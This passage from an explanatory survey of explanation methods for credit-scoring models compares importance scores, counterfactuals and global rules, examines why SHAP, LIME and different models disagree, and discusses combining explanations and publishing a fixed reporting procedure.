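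A regulator who wants an overview of the lender's policy needs rules. Short rule sets have lower fidelity to the model, so the lender should choose a length that the regulator can read and report the rules' fidelity. Most errors may fall close to the approval threshold, where applicants are most likely to dispute a decision, so the lender should report fidelity separately for applicants near the threshold.

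Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner investigating discrimination to ignore the lender's explanations. The examiner can confirm that an explanation matches the model only by submitting cases to the model, and could use the same access to test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on an independent set of cases. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner would have no correct explanation to compare with the lender's.

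This is convincing for a regulator with a specific suspicion, but a regulator without one has to decide where to look. Blind testing takes many queries when features interact. Bilodeau and colleagues estimated about 20,000 for ten features. A rule set can suggest where to start, such as a group of applicants who are refused under the rules regardless of income. Applicants usually have no access to the model, so the advice is of little use to them.

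### What each kind costs

The table compares the practical demands of the three kinds of explanation. The measurements come from studies described earlier, which used different data and models, so they show only the likely scale of these demands.

| | Importance scores | Counterfactuals | Global rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Reasons for refusal, validation | Advice, contesting a decision | Overview of a policy, audits |
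| Access to the model | Queries for LIME and KernelSHAP, tree structure for TreeSHAP, gradients for Integrated Gradients | Queries for most algorithms, gradients for some | Queries, or the model's internal structure |
| Data | A baseline or background sample | Real cases for plausibility, and a list of changeable features | Representative cases, real or invented |
| Measured cost | Patel used 1,500 samples per explanation for KernelSHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Preparing conditional values for Chen and colleagues' gene data took six hours on a laptop. | Checking a finished counterfactual takes one query. The cost of the search depends on the algorithm. | Zhou and colleagues needed up to a million invented cases per split to get the same tree every time. |
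| Randomness | Two runs had a rank correlation of 0.997 with KernelSHAP and 0.944 with LIME. Exact TreeSHAP has no random variation for a fixed background sample. | The number of features DiCE changed varied more with the search seed than with the model's training seed. | With 500,000 cases per split, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. |
| Software defaults to check | The feature_perturbation setting in SHAP, and the division of continuous features into four bins in LIME | DiCE's random version stops at the first valid counterfactual | The order of the columns may decide ties between splits |
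| Main trade-off | The scores add up in SHAP, but don't show whether a change would be enough | No counterfactual is best for proximity, sparsity and plausibility at once | On the Adult census data, nine rules had 90% fidelity and 1,152 rules had 98% |

A lender that uses boosted trees can use TreeSHAP to compute exact feature-importance scores for every refused applicant. Counterfactuals and rules need more human judgement, since someone has to decide which changes are realistic and how many rules a person will read. User studies give no general reason to prefer one kind of explanation.

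### Different methods or different models

Two explanations of a refusal can differ because the lender used two methods on one model or one method on two models, which are separate problems. Suppose the lender has a second model that scores applicants as income + 2 × savings and also approves at a score of 10. It makes the same decisions as the original model for all six applicants in the earlier example.

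| | Original model, 2 × income + savings | Second model, income + 2 × savings |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the refused applicant, (3, 2) | 8 | 7 |
| Importance of income, baseline (4, 3) | −2 | −1 |
| Importance of savings, baseline (4, 3) | −1 | −2 |
| Decision after €10,000 more income | Approve | Refuse |
| Decision after €20,000 more savings | Approve | Approve |

Both sets of scores use the same method and baseline, and each is correct for its own model, so a better explanation method could not remove the difference. One of the original model's two counterfactuals also fails on the second model. Bordt and colleagues similarly found that, on the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

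Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the choice of model matters. In the August credit study, the choice of explanation method mattered more than the choice of model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation for those eight was only 0.43, and the two methods shared only one of their top three. The system combined five models, and their SHAP rankings agreed much more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.78. The loan's grade and its size relative to income were in the top three for all five models.

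The other study found large differences between models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then used SHAP to explain only the cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8% the models shared none of them.

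The findings probably differ mainly because the credit study compared rankings averaged over many applicants, while Thackshanaramana compared rankings for single predictions. If one model ranks income first for Alice and savings first for Bob, and another does the reverse, the two models can have identical average rankings.

The types of model also differed. In the credit study, four of the five models were boosted trees and the fifth was a neural network. Thackshanaramana found an average rank correlation of 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. A linear model can't represent interactions between features, so it has to spread their effect over the individual features.

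The same divide may appear in the credit study. Its logistic regression, a comparison model outside the combined system, gave some of its largest weights to the interest rate and past defaults, which ranked twelfth and sixteenth in the combined system.

But the type of model explains only part of the disagreement. The five models form ten pairs, six of which consist of two tree-based models. The top three differed in 87.6% of the pairs that included the logistic regression, so they must have differed in about 70% of the pairs of tree-based models.

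The measures also differed in strictness. In the 76.8% figure, two models count as different even if they share two of their top three features. The credit study's overlap was eight in ten, but two random lists of ten from 17 features would share about six.

Some of the gap between trees and linear models may also come from the explanation method. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and the two can use different value functions or explain different outputs. When the study used LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which makes different models look more alike, but using the same method for every model could also have shrunk the gap, and the results aren't enough to tell the two causes apart.

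A control experiment was meant to rule out random variation in training by comparing two XGBoost models (a type of boosted tree) trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their rank correlation was exactly 1, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models were probably identical. The result doesn't show that separately trained models of one type always agree. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55.

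Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that make the same prediction. Explanations with a score above 0.7 had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with that of another model left out of the calculation, compared with 34.1% for those below 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests flagging explanations with low scores as uncertain.

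This score is more useful to validators than to applicants. An applicant wants to know why the lender's model refused the loan, and the answer is no less true if explanations of models the lender never used differ from it. Validators can use the score before the lender commits to a model. If two equally accurate models rely on different features, the lender can choose the one whose features it is prepared to defend as reasons for a refusal.

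### Investigating a disagreement

If two methods disagree about the same model, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the probability of default, and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a larger budget, such as more samples.
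4. Report a substantive disagreement only if nothing in the first three steps explains the difference.

The disagreement between SHAP and LIME in the August credit study fails at the second step because SHAP compared each applicant with a background sample of 200 people, while LIME measured effects in a neighbourhood of altered inputs. The study also averaged SHAP scores over 100 applicants but LIME scores over only 50.

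These differences could explain the strangest result, where LIME ranked outright home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. LIME's coefficient shows how much the prediction would change if ownership changed. SHAP gives ownership a score close to zero for anyone whose ownership status is typical of the background sample. If few people in the data own their homes outright, the feature could have a large LIME coefficient and a small average SHAP score without either method being wrong.

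The protocol can't always resolve a disagreement. LIME has no baseline in the sense that SHAP does, so the two may never match at the second step. The lender then has to return to the applicant's question and choose the method that answers it.

### Combining explanations

Averaging is the simplest way to turn several explanations into one. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each method's scores to ranks and takes the mean. A weighted version gives more influence to methods that agree with the others. One measure of agreement is whether cases with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another.

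The combined ranking depends on which methods the lender includes. For the applicant with an income of €10,000 and savings of €50,000, the plain gradient ranks income first and Integrated Gradients ranks savings first, so averaging the two gives a tie. Adding SmoothGrad puts income ahead, because SmoothGrad is a version of the plain gradient, while adding KernelSHAP puts savings ahead. Weighting each method by its agreement with the others makes this worse, because a method gets more weight when the lender includes similar ones.

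The gradient and Integrated Gradients also measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of an extra euro and Integrated Gradients measures the contribution to the total, so their average measures neither. The August credit study similarly says of its own combined scores that when two rankings disagree on order, their average is an artefact of how the study scaled them.

Pirie and colleagues tested their combined scores by using them as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour classifier. This test shows whether the highlighted features help predict the outcome, which is only weak evidence that the black-box model relies on them.

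Another option is to report only what the methods share. Pirie and colleagues describe a display that colours a feature green if LIME and SHAP agree on its sign and red if they do not. A validator can use this to see quickly where to investigate. But giving a refused applicant in the United States only the shared results could be unlawful, because Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to leave out a principal reason. Based on the average rankings in the August credit study, a lender that reported only the features in both methods' top three would have just one reason to give.

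Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness, because methods can share a flaw. LIME and KernelSHAP both feed the model unrealistic inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack that exploits this with a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves differently on the unrealistic inputs. Both methods then produce harmless-looking explanations. A lender that trusted their agreement would miss the discrimination, but directly comparing the model's decisions on real applicants could reveal it.

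### Training a model so that explanations agree

Developers can also change the model itself. They can add a penalty for disagreement to the loss that the model minimises in training, for example

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explanation methods

where λ sets how much agreement matters. A larger λ pushes the model towards simpler behaviour near each input, where different neighbourhoods give similar answers. This could benefit a lender that wants a smoother model anyway.

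However, the penalty doesn't reward true explanations. A model that gave every applicant the same score would minimise the disagreement, since no feature would have any effect, but it would be useless for lending. Less extreme models may also become less accurate as their explanations agree more. Even if the two explanation methods in the penalty agree, a third may not agree with them.

A training penalty is easier to justify if it targets something other than agreement between explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions constraints that developers apply in training when experts have identified invalid reasons for a prediction. A lender could, for instance, penalise any effect of an applicant's postcode. The experts might be wrong, but the lender would at least have a reason for wanting the model to ignore postcode.

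### Fixing and publishing the procedure

The remaining remedy is to choose the procedure before seeing the explanations and apply it to everyone. This matters most in adversarial settings, because outsiders can rarely detect selective choice of explanations afterwards. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers of counterfactuals publish the complete procedure, including every setting, the random seeds and the limit on computation, which should be stated in iterations instead of minutes so that a faster computer doesn't change the result. They also suggest that policy should fix the seeds in advance, and that sectors such as banking should agree on common standards.

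*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for importance scores. The table shows the checklist with the survey's invented example of a lender using TreeSHAP to explain a credit-risk model.

| Item | What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | Features, and any grouping or rescaling | 14 columns of the credit data |
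| 3 | Baseline | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| 4 | Value function or distribution of altered inputs | Interventional |
| 5 | Path or sampling strategy | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| 6 | Axioms that the method satisfies | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and others |
| 7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact, so no sampling error |
| 8 | Sanity checks | Scores change almost completely when the model is randomised |
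| 9 | Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 when the test adds noise |
| 10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example shows how short such a report can be, but it has gaps. The full text of item 9 requires measures of both stability and faithfulness, and the example gives only infidelity, which measures faithfulness. The entry for item 7 is true only for the 1,000 cases chosen. Another 1,000 would give slightly different scores, so the lender should also record how it selected the cases.

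The checklist covers only importance scores. A lender needs a similar record for counterfactuals that lists the distance measure, the features held fixed and the method for breaking ties. For global decision rules, the lender should record the cases on which it measured fidelity and the maximum rule length. The checklist is the survey's proposal, and no regulator has to accept it.

Publishing a procedure makes an explanation reproducible, but not necessarily good. A lender could announce that it will compare every applicant with the approved applicant at (4, 3). Anyone could then follow the procedure and get income as the main reason for refusing the applicant at (3, 2), although both baselines in the US commentary point to savings.
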